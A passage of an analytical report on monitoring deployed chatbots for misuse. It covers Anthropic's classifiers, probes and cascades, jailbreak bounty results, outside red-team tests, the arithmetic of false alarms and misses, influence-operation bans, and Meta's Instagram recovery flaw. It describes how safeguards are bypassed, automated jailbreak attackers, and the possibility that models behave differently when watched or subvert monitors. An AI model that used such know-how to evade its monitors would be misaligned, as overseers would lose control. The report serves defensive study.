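Some systems faced far more attacks than others, so the team divided the number of vulnerabilities by the number of queries. For example, 13 vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries is a rate of 0.0187 per thousand. The team counted only queries from participants with a refusal rate above 5%, because some people may have used their access for ordinary work. The result is not a miss rate, because a participant may get harmful answers to many individual prompts without finding an approach broad enough to count as a vulnerability.

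### Judging the reply together with its prompt

Sharma and colleagues' design used one classifier for the prompt and another for the reply, so neither saw the whole exchange. Further testing exposed two weaknesses. Some requests do not look harmful until the model starts to work out what they mean, and some replies look harmless when read without the request.

Disguises like these also make the chatbot less useful to the attacker. The team tested two of them on Claude Opus 4 with GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and to 32.3% with the other. This loss of accuracy is itself some protection, but the difference between the two results suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

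The team replaced the separate input and output classifiers with an exchange classifier. It checks the prompt first, then reads the prompt and reply together, in batches of tokens, as the model writes the reply. The existing input classifier worked well in this role without special training. Computation still rose by 50% because a larger model now had to read the replies.

In the bounty, participants found two high-risk vulnerabilities in 226,000 queries, less than half the rate for the older design. Four attacks on the older design had gotten answers to all eight questions at the required level, and participants estimated that these attacks took an average of 27 hours of work. Only one attack on the exchange classifier got answers to all eight at that level, and it took 100 hours.

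### A probe that follows the reply

To reduce compute, the team trained a linear probe on the internal states of every layer of the guarded model. With 46 layers of 4,096 numbers each, the probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

The team averaged the scores over 16 neighbouring tokens during training so that one stray token would not stop a reply. In use, the monitor keeps a running average that gives recent tokens the most weight, so it has to store only one number between tokens.

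The training labels caused another problem, because they apply to whole exchanges. Suppose two exchanges begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one of them turns harmful later. Ordinary training would treat that paragraph as harmful in one case and harmless in the other, and push the probe towards a score of 50% for it. The team instead weighted the error at each position t by

weight(t) = exp(s(t)) / [exp(s(1)) + exp(s(2)) + … + exp(s(n))]

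where s(t) is the smoothed score at that position. If an exchange has three positions with scores of −3, −3 and 2, the first two get weights of less than 1% each and the third gets nearly 99%. In a harmful exchange, the probe can then give the harmless opening a low score almost without penalty. In a harmless exchange, nearly the whole penalty falls on the false alarm at the third position, which is appropriate because one such alarm would cut off the reply.

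The team tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from people whose attacks were not in the training data. It missed about 1.4% of the attacks, nearly matching a classifier built from the language model Claude Haiku 4.5. Leaving out the smoothing, the weighting or some of the layers made the probe worse. However, it flagged more harmless scientific requests than the classifiers. Because the attacks were recorded, nobody could adapt them to the probe.

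### The cascade and the value of different mistakes

The team's first cascade used two language models. The smaller one, which cost about a third as much to run as the larger, screened all traffic and passed on about 10%. The cascade therefore cost 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times as much as running the larger model on everything, and the first stage accounted for 77% of that. Using a probe for the first stage removes almost all of that stage's cost. In the final version, which the team calls production-grade, the probe passes on about 5.5% of traffic, so the total is about 0.055 times the cost of running the larger model on everything. That is roughly an eighth of the first cascade's cost, in line with the saving the team reports.

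For the exchanges that the probe passes on, the final verdict uses both detectors:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Combining the probe with the Haiku classifier helps more when they miss different attacks, as with a monitor and refusal training. On the recorded attacks, the rank correlation between the probe's scores and the Haiku classifier's was lower than that between the scores of two separate language-model classifiers. The probe had learned from similar data, so the difference is probably because internal states contain different clues than the text does. The combination also stopped more attacks than either did alone.

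This is good evidence that the two detectors complement each other, although the correlation covers scores for all attempts, not just the misses. The team also chose the weights for this comparison on the same data it used to measure the result. That probably made little difference, since equal weights did almost as well.

### Four systems and a month of real traffic

| Monitor | Guarded model | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Vulnerabilities per thousand queries | Relative computing cost | Real traffic refused |
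|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Separate input and output classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two language models | Claude Opus 4 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Production-grade: probe, then probe and classifier | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

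The last figure in the table comes from a shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. Out of a million exchanges, the probe would have sent about 55,000 to the second stage, and the system would have flagged about 500.

Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, describes the 0.05% as refusals of harmless queries. The figure is strictly a flag rate, since some of the 500 flags may have been for real attempts to get help with weapons. But because nearly all traffic is harmless, the false positive rate can hardly be higher than 0.05%.

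The summary also calls this an 87% drop from the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues measured. Most of that drop came before the new design, since the team's own version of the older design refused only 0.073% of traffic. Both intermediate systems refused slightly less than the final one. The clear gain is that the final system needs less computation. Anthropic estimates that it would add about 1% if it guarded Claude Opus 4.

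### Whether one vulnerability is really fewer than thirteen

The final system had the lowest rate of vulnerabilities, with one found in 198,000 queries over an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks. But one vulnerability is very little to calculate a rate from. At the older design's rate, the same number of queries would have produced only 3.7 vulnerabilities.

A simple test starts from the assumption that the two systems are equally hard to break. Together they had 14 vulnerabilities in 893,000 queries, and the final system received 22.2% of those queries. Each vulnerability would then have a 22.2% chance of belonging to the final system. The probability that it gets at most one of the 14 is

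0.778¹⁴ + 14 × 0.222 × 0.778¹³ ≈ 0.03 + 0.12 = 0.15

A difference at least this favourable would therefore occur by chance about one time in seven. The result points towards an improvement but does not establish one. The same calculation for other pairs shows which conclusions have more support:

| Comparison | One-sided probability if the true rates are equal |
|---|---:|
| Final system and older design | 0.15 |
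| Exchange classifier and older design | 0.25 |
| Final system and cascade of two language models | 0.51 |
| All three newer systems together and older design | 0.045 |

The last row combines 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries. It gives moderate support for judging the reply together with its prompt, as all three newer systems do. That support should be discounted somewhat because this is one of several comparisons that someone could make after seeing the results. The results don't show that the final system is harder to break than the cascade before it, but they suggest that it did about as well at an eighth of the cost.

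The calculation also treats queries as independent, but one person may send thousands of related prompts and then report several versions of the same discovery. The probabilities therefore make the evidence look stronger than it is.

The tests differed in other ways too. Newer Claude models may refuse more attacks on their own, and the bounty results would count those refusals as the monitor's successes. The team thinks this effect is small, because Sharma and colleagues had found that the classifiers mattered most. For the last two systems, the team also replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants sample questions with their rubrics, raised the top reward and paid less for attacks that answered fewer questions. The samples should have helped attackers, making the newer systems look worse, but the lower pay for partial successes may have discouraged people from reporting them,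 making the systems look better.

### Attackers outside the bounty

In the bounty, nobody got the cascade of two language models to answer all eight questions in enough detail. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports in a footnote that experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for the cascade, with substantial effort and automated tools. The bounty's result therefore depended on who took part and what tools they used. The footnote does not mention a similar break of the final system.

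Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind write that their own probes and cascades "do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive adversarial attacks". They cite other researchers who argue that stopping such attacks is extremely difficult and perhaps impossible. This does not necessarily contradict Anthropic's results, because a monitor can greatly increase the work an attack requires and still fail against everyone who does that work. The Gemini monitors also had no access to the chatbot's reply.

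AISI's findings fit both accounts. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* reports that every system the institute tested could be bypassed in some way. But the time its testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, about a 40-fold increase. The speaker in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, attributes the increase to targeted investment by companies, for example in separate classifiers and additional training, rather than to more capable models. Such protection covers the subjects a company has invested in protecting. For one model, a jailbreak took about five hours in a narrow area of biological misuse and much less time in other harmful categories.

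Hours of human effort may also become a poor measure of how well a monitor resists attack. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Once someone has built such a tool, later attacks may take little skilled work.

### Later tests in 2026

Anthropic used the same arrangement, a probe followed by a language-model classifier, to guard Claude Fable 5 against misuse for hacking. The tests before release covered longer tasks that required the model to use tools over many steps. Some testers attacked Fable 5, and others attacked Claude Opus 4.8 protected by very similar safeguards.

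| Test | Guarded model | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bounty | Opus 4.8 | About 100,000 attempts and 1,000 hours | No universal jailbreak; two that worked on one task each |
| Private bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
| AISI | Fable 5 | A few hours | Answers to single questions |
| AISI, continued | Fable 5 | About two more days | Several steps of longer tasks, some of the time |
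| Trajectory Labs, a testing company | Opus 4.8 | Five days adapting an earlier attack | Working exploit for a flaw in the browser Firefox |

The bounties look much more reassuring than the other tests, but their participants had no direct programming access to the model, so they could not automate their attacks heavily. They also could not return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block. AISI combined manual and automated methods. It cautions that its results are interim and that the time it needed does not measure the strength of the safeguards, because it had to adapt its methods to long tasks.

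Anthropic had expected the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by leading experts, but the classifiers did not last that long on single questions. When Fable 5 was released, AISI had no reliable method for getting past them on complete long tasks, though it was still working on one.

Anthropic also built an automated attacker from a version of Claude Opus 4.7 without refusal training. It could work on a target for up to 400 turns and return to an earlier point when blocked. It completed 73% of a set of short hacking tasks on Opus 4.7 and 57% on Opus 4.8, both with their usual safeguards, but 5% on Fable 5. This is the most useful comparison of the group because the same adaptive attacker faced all three. But the models differ as well as the monitors, so the monitor may not account for all of the improvement.

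In July, Timm, Struppek and colleagues at FAR.AI compared models from four companies in *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). They combined known jailbreak techniques in 1,000 random ways and 500 ways that experts had chosen. They called a combination universal for a model if it succeeded more than 75% of the time in at least one of five dangerous fields. Of the expert combinations, 385 were universal for xAI's Grok 4.5, 231 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none for Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

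The test deliberately excluded attacks that adjust to a model's responses, so the two models with counts of zero might still fail against an attacker who does this. The high counts are more informative, because a product that fails against prepared attacks will also fail against someone who adapts them. The test compared complete products, so it does not separate the effect of monitors from that of refusal training.

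### What counts as a break

The US government learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards, and applied export controls to the model three days after its release. The model had identified several software flaws for the researchers and, in one case, written code to demonstrate an exploit. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the bypass gave attackers nothing new, since less capable models could find the same flaws and every model the company tested could write the same demonstration. Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but raises more false alarms in routine coding. Like any result from a fixed test, that figure doesn't show how well the classifier would block new techniques.

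SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* describes another public jailbreak claim that Anthropic rejected. To make such disputes easier to settle, Anthropic drafted a scale that rates a jailbreak by how much it adds to an attacker's abilities, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack and how easy it is to find. A common scale would help because people now use "broken" for everything from one borderline answer to a method that works across a whole field. But a developer that grades jailbreaks of its own product has an interest in low scores, so outside graders would make the ratings more credible.

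The choice of threshold also affects how robust a monitor appears. Anthropic set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that an attacker who got slightly past the threshold would still be far from anything dangerous. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* reports that the safeguards activated in under 5% of sessions on average. This figure is not directly comparable with the 0.05% in the shadow deployment, because a session may contain many exchanges and Fable 5's classifiers cover more subjects. Even so, Fable 5 achieved its test results with a much more cautious setting than an ordinary chatbot has. When a classifier did activate, users usually got an answer from Opus 4.8 instead of a refusal, which made the false alarms easier to tolerate.

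By September, Anthropic had reduced false positives from their level at Fable 5's launch while keeping a wide margin for the next version, Claude Fable 5.1. That model's *System Card* (2026) also reports no evidence of a jailbreak of "critical" severity, the highest level on the company's draft scale.

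## What live traffic and practitioners reveal

An operator needs live traffic to learn how many customers a monitor will interrupt, how long they will wait at the busiest hour and how much the reviewing will cost. A bounty test is a poor substitute because its participants attack on purpose, while most customers of a support chatbot just want to find their parcel. Some kinds of abuse also appear only in live traffic, because nobody thought to test for them. Google already runs probes in Gemini, and Anthropic's shadow deployment flagged 0.05% of a month's exchanges. Such figures are hard to interpret because nobody has labelled live traffic.

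### Nine attacks among 500 flags

Suppose a chatbot handles one million conversations, ten of which contain an attack. The monitor flags 500 conversations and catches nine of the ten attacks, so only 1.8% of its flags are right. Yet its miss rate of 10% and its false positive rate of about 0.05% (491 out of 999,990) would both look excellent in a test.

The general formula is

share of flags that are right = a(1 − m) / [a(1 − m) + (1 − a)f]

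where a is the share of conversations that contain an attack, m is the miss rate and f is the false positive rate. With the same monitor, the result depends almost entirely on how common attacks are:

| Attacks per million conversations | Attacks caught | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 9 | 491 | 1.8% |
| 100 | 90 | 491 | 15.5% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 491 | 64.7% |
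| 500,000 | 450,000 | 246 | 99.9% |

The last row resembles a test collection, whereas a customer support chatbot is probably much closer to the first.

If the monitor blocks every flagged conversation automatically, it turns away about 55 innocent people for each attack it stops. That may be acceptable if the attackers want help with a weapon, since 491 people in a million is not many. It is harder to defend if they want small refunds they aren't owed. The false alarms also fall unevenly, because a chemistry teacher or a security engineer may set off the monitor every week. Suspending an account after one flag would be a mistake about 98% of the time. A milder response, such as delaying the refund or asking the customer to confirm their identity, does less harm when the alarm is false.

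Human reviewers can sort the flags, but at five minutes each, 500 flags take about 42 hours. A service with ten million conversations a day would need about 52 reviewers working eight hours a day. A reviewer who reads 50 flags will find, on average, less than one real attack, and may get into the habit of marking everything harmless. If reviewers wrongly dismiss two of the nine attacks, the overall miss rate rises from 10% to 30%.

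A second automatic check before human review helps a great deal. If it removes 95% of the false alarms and keeps all nine attacks, the reviewers receive about 34 conversations, roughly a quarter of them real attacks.

### Why misses stay hidden

The tenth attack is somewhere among the 999,500 conversations that the monitor did not flag. The operator can look for such misses by having staff read a random sample of n unflagged conversations. If a share q of them contain an attack, the chance of finding none is (1 − q)ⁿ. A clean sample therefore rules out, with 95% confidence, any q large enough to make that chance smaller than 5%. The limit is where

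(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives q ≈ 3/n

After reading 3,000 unflagged conversations and finding no attacks, the operator can conclude only that attacks make up less than about one in 1,000 of all unflagged conversations. There could still be nearly 1,000 missed attacks. Since the monitor caught nine, its miss rate could be anything from zero to 99%.

To rule out a rate of ten misses per million, staff would have to read about 300,000 conversations, more than twelve years of full-time work for one person. This calculation assumes that staff recognise every attack. If they notice only half, the bound doubles to 6/n. For example, a leaked address is easy to overlook when nothing in the conversation shows whose it is.

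Staff will find more missed attacks per hour if they read conversations that scored just below the threshold. However, this gives no information about attacks that scored as low as ordinary messages, which are the ones the operator knows least about. Planting known attacks in the traffic measures the miss rate for those attacks only, much like a test collection.

Another method is to run a second monitor and compare the two. If the second monitor finds eight attacks and the first caught six of them, the first appears to catch about three-quarters of all attacks. This estimate is too optimistic if the two monitors tend to miss the same attacks.

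### Patterns across sessions and accounts

An operator can catch more abusers with a weak monitor by counting flags per account instead of judging each message separately. Suppose the monitor flags 0.05% of harmless messages but only 5% of the abusive messages from a particular user. If an ordinary user sends 200 harmless messages a month and the abuser sends 200 abusive ones, the ordinary user gets an average of 0.1 flags and the abuser gets ten. An operator who investigates every account with three or more flags in a month would have a better than 99% chance of finding the abuser. About 15 of every 100,000 ordinary accounts would also get three or more flags by chance.

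This assumes that flags are independent, which they aren't for the chemistry teacher, so the real number of innocent accounts would be higher. An abuser can also spread the messages over several accounts, which the operator then has to link.

OpenAI's case study *“Data Center Bandwagon” Campaign* (June 2026) shows what such links can reveal. It describes a cluster of accounts, probably from China, that produced social media posts criticising American data centres. The people behind the accounts wrote their prompts in Simplified Chinese and posed as Americans from various backgrounds. A complaint about a data centre is ordinary political speech that no classifier should flag, so the deception becomes apparent only when someone compares the accounts.

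On 8 October 2026, OpenAI announced in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* that it had banned two more clusters. One was Russian and ran a fake research organisation in Latin America, whose local staff apparently did not know whom they were working for, as Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. The other was Iranian and used seven fake Western journalists and nearly 100 articles, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). A chatbot's help with such a campaign is a security failure if the rules of the company running the chatbot forbid it, and OpenAI's bans imply that its rules do.

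According to a summary in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the Russian operators used ChatGPT mainly to write internal reports to an unknown superior. They also used it to fake leaked documents, but in most cases OpenAI did not see them create campaign material with it. A monitor that checked each reply for propaganda would have found little in the internal reports. Yet those reports revealed influence campaigns that nobody had previously attributed to Russia, Huo (2026) notes in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*. They are imperfect evidence of what the campaigns achieved, because people who report to a superior have a reason to exaggerate.

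Refusal training can stop a single reply, but the user is still free to ask for something else. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes another case, in which the company's models refused to write personal attacks on the Chinese dissident Li Ying. Account-level monitoring can lead to a ban, which ends the use of that account but usually comes late. The Iranian network had already placed its articles by the time OpenAI announced that it had closed the accounts.

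### What developers' reports leave out

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including hacking, surveillance, fraud and biological misuse. Anthropic describes the cases as the most notable and novel it found and says they "aren't typical misuse". They are useful for learning what abusers try, but of little use for estimating how common each kind of abuse is.

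Readers cannot calculate a miss rate from a list of detected operations, because the list leaves out the operations that nobody detected. Twenty disrupted operations might be 20 out of 21 or 20 out of 2,000. Readers also cannot calculate a false positive rate from a set of chosen cases, because they would need to know how many innocent accounts the company investigated or banned.

It is also hard to tell which protection caught the misuse. *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (Ortutay, 2026) describes a request for help with a grant application for research on making the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Anthropic's "systems" blocked it, which could mean refusal training, a classifier or both. An OpenAI case from August began with an investigation into AI-generated social media posts, so an automatic monitor may have played little part in discovering it.

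Only one of Anthropic's cases involved its Fable or Mythos-class models. It was an attempt at illicit distillation, which means training another model on Claude's answers. The cases don't show whether the stronger safeguards on those models deterred abusers, because Fable 5 came out only in June, near the end of the period, and abuse of it may have gone unnoticed.

Even perfect monitoring by one company would show only part of an operation. In February 2026 OpenAI noted that threat activity is rarely limited to one platform and that abusers may use different AI models at different stages of their work. Each provider may then see only a few tasks that look harmless.

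Developers also decide what to publish. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, quotes Anthropic's chief executive as saying of his company's model documentation and risk reports that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". The same is true of misuse reports, though he was not discussing them. Outside evaluators with access to a company's flags, bans and appeals could publish the missing totals without identifying any users.

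### Anthropic's pause in November 2026

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay of 30 November, Amodei (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models (its most capable ones) until it could improve its misuse classifiers. The company had found the classifiers "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require", in a passage quoted in CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026).

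News coverage partly confused this pause with another measure in the essay, a delay of at least six weeks in pretraining, the first and longest stage of building a model. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, distinguishes the two. The pretraining delay is mainly meant to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment. Only the release pause depends on the classifiers. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic has also moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and is moving more than 100 others.

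The pause matters as evidence because it goes against Anthropic's commercial interest, at least in the short run, and because the company has more data on its classifiers than any outsider. The classifiers need not have got worse. If a new model doubles the harm that a successful jailbreak can do, a monitor has to halve its miss rate to keep the expected harm constant. Without published error rates or a stated standard, outsiders cannot tell how far short the classifiers fall, or whether the problem is missed attacks, false alarms or both.

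### What practitioners told NIST

Few operators have Anthropic's resources, and most publish nothing about their monitors. The broadest account of their difficulties is NIST's report AI 800-4, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, March 2026). It draws on 87 papers and three workshops with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. The report sorts this material into six categories of monitoring: functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts.

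Security monitoring shares all but one of its listed barriers with other kinds of monitoring. The exception is that a model may behave differently when it is being monitored. Some attendees wondered whether a model might actively try to subvert its monitor.

Rao and colleagues class fragmented logs, for example, as an operational problem, but these logs can also defeat a security rule such as the one for password-reset links. If one system records the verification and another records the sending, the link can appear to go out first when the second system's clock is a few seconds slow. The monitor then raises a false alarm. If the second system fails to record the sending, the monitor misses any violation. Agents that run on many machines make this worse, because communication delays prevent anyone from recording all their states at the same instant.

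Attendees thought that either monitoring must become cheap enough to be practical or companies must accept paying more for it. Some pointed out that nobody will pay for monitoring as an extra feature unless customers want it. Cascades have made the computation much cheaper, but attendees worried about the cost of human reviewers and the shortage of qualified staff. One warned that an organisation without enough experts could develop blind spots and become overconfident.

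Information sharing was also weak. Developers may not know how people use their models unless the businesses that deploy them monitor that use and share the results. Attendees were unsure where to report a model's misbehaviour, as opposed to an ordinary software flaw, and saw few incentives to report at all. Incident databases each apply their own criteria, and attendees complained that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage. Rao and colleagues also cite Kevin Klyman, who found little public information on how developers respond to breaches of their rules or whether users can appeal. Without better sharing, an attack that one operator has learned to block may keep working against others.

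These findings deserve more weight on some subjects than on others. People who run monitors know first-hand whether their logs are incomplete and their budgets too small. They know much less about how many attacks they miss, because misses are hard to sample. The attendees had little experience with deceptive models and mostly had questions about them.

The number of remarks about a problem at the workshops does not measure how common or serious it is among operators. The organisers asked for gaps and barriers, so they were bound to collect complaints. At the largest workshop, 84 of the 157 attendees described themselves as academic researchers and about 42 as deployers or distributors, with some choosing more than one role. The organisers took notes instead of recording the sessions, and the quotations are anonymous and only nearly verbatim. The literature review stopped in June 2025, before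 most of the experiments on probes and cascades.

### Who reads the conversations

Checking a monitor requires people to read strangers' conversations. In the example above, 491 of the 500 flagged conversations are innocent, as are practically all of the 3,000 in the random sample. Users may have told the chatbot about an illness or a debt. Rao and colleagues list the risk to privacy as a barrier to monitoring, but their report recommends no retention periods, so operators have to work these out themselves.

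A reasonable starting point is to keep only what each kind of monitoring needs:

| Monitoring | Minimum record | Who needs access | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inline probe | A running score | Nobody | Until the reply ends |
| Rule for reset links | Account, address and time of each event | Software, and an auditor after an alarm | While the verification is valid |
| Review of flags | Text of the flagged conversation | A few trained reviewers | Until the review and any appeal end |
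| Account-level monitoring | Flags and dates for each account | Investigators | Long enough to cover the pattern |

The reset rule does not need readable addresses. Software can use a secret key to turn each address into a code and then check whether two codes match, so a thief who gets the log but not the key learns little. This precaution is worthwhile because leaking a log of everyone's conversations would expose much more than any single reply that the monitor blocks.

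Removing names is not enough to make a log anonymous. Rao and colleagues cite research showing that the times and details of an agent's activities could identify its user even when the account's identifier does not. Summaries, such as the general patterns of use that Anthropic's tool Clio reports, protect people better. But Clio's developers acknowledge a trade-off between privacy and detail, and a summary broad enough to protect everyone may hide the one account an investigator is looking for. Sharing logs with other companies is even harder, because the logs may contain personal data that an operator cannot legally pass on without consent.

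Account-level monitoring creates the sharpest conflict over retention. If an abuser sends one suspicious message a week for six months, an operator that deletes everything after 30 days never has more than five of the 26 messages at once. Keeping the flags and dates for six months but the text for only 30 days would preserve the pattern and expose much less user data. But investigators couldn't read the older messages to check whether the flags were right, and a customer appealing a ban would have no record of what they had written in them.

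## Incidents in which built-in defences failed

In April and May 2026, thieves used Meta's support chatbot to take over as many as 20,225 Instagram accounts. A year earlier, Microsoft had fixed a flaw that let a stranger's email make its office assistant, Copilot, send out confidential data. Enough is public about both incidents to examine which defence failed, whether a monitor was running, who noticed and how quickly, and what harm followed. Meta's chatbot broke almost exactly the rule about password-reset links described earlier, and no known monitor checked for this. The attack on Copilot got past the monitor it had.

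### How the Instagram takeovers worked

Meta launched its AI support assistant across Facebook and Instagram in March 2026. Meta (2026) announced that the assistant could reset passwords and typically answered in under five seconds. The company had also started offering it to people who could not log in, beginning with selected cases in the US and Canada. These users are the hardest to serve safely because they have not yet proved their identity.

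According to Krebs on Security (2026), pro-Iranian hackers released a video of the method on the messaging service Telegram. The attacker uses a VPN to appear to be in the victim's area, requests a password reset and chooses to chat with the assistant. The attacker then asks it to link a new email address to the account. The assistant sends a one-time code to that address, and the code lets the attacker set a new password.

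Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter of 5 June to Nebraska's attorney general, explains the software failure. People locked out of their accounts could ask the tool to send a reset link to their email address. A bug elsewhere in the code kept the system from properly comparing that address with the one on the account, so it sent the link to addresses that didn't match instead of rejecting them.

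One built-in defence, two-factor authentication, did hold. It requires a second proof of identity at login, such as a code sent to the owner's phone. Quartz (2026) reports that the attack bypassed it, but Meta wrote in its letter that attackers could log in only where the owner had not enabled it. According to Krebs on Security, the hackers also admitted that their method failed on protected accounts. Their admission is good evidence because they had reason to exaggerate what the method could do.

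Quartz relays a report that Meta's support system treated location as a sign of ownership, and that the VPN therefore kept automated defences from stepping in. Meta was developing a better monitor, an AI system that judges a whole trace. Its March announcement describes early tests in which such a system prevented a takeover by combining a login from a new location, a changed password and edits to the profile, each of which looked harmless alone. But Meta planned to deploy these systems over several years, and neither the announcement nor the breach letter mentions one on the account-recovery tool. A VPN would also have hidden the new login location.

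### What the figure of 20,225 counts

According to Gizmodo, the total and the start date of 17 April come from Meta's filing with the attorney general of Maine. News outlets disagree about what the total means. Whittaker (2026), in *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, writes that Meta notified "at least" 20,225 people, while SecurityWeek writes that roughly 20,000 accounts "may have been hacked".

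The Nebraska letter supports the more cautious reading. It counts 37 people in the state who had no two-factor authentication, whose password the tool had reset and whose account an outsider had probably entered. Meta calls this an upper bound, because in some cases the person who entered the account may have been its real owner. If the company compiled the national total the same way, there were at most 20,225 takeovers.

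The number of misdirected reset links may be higher. Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* reports that attackers could also request resets for accounts with two-factor authentication, although they could not get into those accounts. Each reset link sent this way was also a security failure, because the system sent it to an address that the rules did not allow.

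Meta says it does not know what personal information the attackers accessed, if any. They could have read direct messages, birth dates and contact details. Many wanted the account names, because collectors pay for short ones. The hackers claimed to have taken names worth more than half a million dollars, according to Krebs on Security. Victims included the beauty retailer Sephora and John Bentivegna, the chief master sergeant of the US Space Force, whose account briefly displayed pro-Iranian images. The dormant Instagram account of the Obama White House also briefly displayed such images, but Meta disputes that the attackers took it over in this way, according to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*. Some victims found no way to reach a human at Meta, according to 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*.

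### Who noticed first

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| March | Meta launches the assistant; talk of the flaw reportedly begins on Telegram |
| 17 April | Takeovers begin, according to the Maine filing |
| 30–31 May | Researchers warn about the flaw on X; instructions spread on Telegram |
| 31 May | Meta discovers the flaw and disables the tool |
| 1 June | Meta announces that it has fixed the problem |
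| 2 June | More users report losing their accounts |
| 5 June | Meta writes to state attorneys general |

Meta says it found out on 31 May, 44 days after the takeovers began, but does not explain how. On 1 June, 404 Media wrote that videos and screenshots of the method had been circulating for several days. According to Quartz, 404 Media also traced discussion of the flaw back to March. If that is right, outsiders knew about the flaw weeks before the first takeover in Meta's filing.

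A user of Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, also tried to warn Meta. In *Tell HN*, a post addressed to any Meta employees who might be reading, parable (2026) said that attackers had been exploiting the flaw for at least a few days and had taken more than 100 valuable accounts, and advised Meta to switch the feature off. The poster later added that the flaw was still open when the warning was posted. If so, the warning came before Meta shut the feature down, but Meta may already have known about the flaw by then.

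Outsiders almost certainly noticed the problem before Meta did, since the attackers knew about it and so did people who read their channels. It is less certain that one of these outsiders alerted Meta. An internal alarm could have gone off on the same weekend as the public warnings, but that would be quite a coincidence after six weeks without one, and no account of the incident attributes the discovery to an internal alarm.

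### Takeovers after the announced fix

According to its letter, Meta disabled the tool on the day it discovered the exploitation. It also cancelled every reset link that the tool's faulty code had generated, then required a new identity check before anyone could access an affected account.

On Monday 1 June, the company's spokesman Andy Stone said the problem was already fixed. On Tuesday, more people reported that they had lost their accounts. Members of a Telegram channel claimed the method still worked and offered stolen names for sale, according to TechCrunch's *Instagram is alerting users who were targeted by hackers* (2026). Whittaker also interprets the Maine listing to mean that the takeovers lasted into that week.

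This does not establish that the flaw was still open. TechCrunch cautions that the newly reported accounts may have been taken over using other techniques. Some owners may only have noticed on Tuesday that they had lost an account on Sunday, and people selling stolen names have a reason to say they can get more. But Meta's letter came from its lawyers several days later. Reports of takeovers continued after the announcement, and nobody has shown publicly whether any of those takeovers began after the shutdown.

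### Prompt injection or a missing identity check

Krebs on Security quotes Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at the telecommunications company Lumen, who compares the chatbot to a human support worker whom a caller talks into breaking the rules. His comparison implies that the model was too easy to persuade. Meta, however, states in its letter that the tool "worked properly and functioned as intended" and that the fault lay in other code. Willison (2026), in *1st June 2026*, thinks the attack hardly qualifies as prompt injection and blames Meta for connecting a chatbot to account recovery in a way that let an attacker take over an account with one request.

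Meta and Willison are right about the main point, although Meta has an interest in clearing its AI product, and "functioned as intended" overstates how well the tool worked, since it handed over other people's accounts. A prompt injection relies on text having authority that it should not have, whereas this chatbot was supposed to take requests from whoever was typing. An owner who had lost an old mailbox might have written the same message as the thief, so even a model that nobody could manipulate would have needed information from outside the conversation about which addresses belonged to the account to tell them apart.

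A guard model trained to recognise jailbreaks and injections would therefore probably not have flagged anything. An operator who classified this incident as prompt injection and bought a better injection detector would have chosen the wrong monitor.

### Whether the reset rule would have caught it

The rule in the earlier section allows a reset link to go only to an address already verified for the account. A monitor that applied that rule to every reset link would have raised an alarm on 17 April, at the first takeover. An inline monitor would have held the link back. A monitor that checked the logs each night would have been too late to protect the first victims, but it could have alerted Meta the next morning instead of six weeks later. The alarm would have needed no tuning, because no reset link should have gone to an unverified address.

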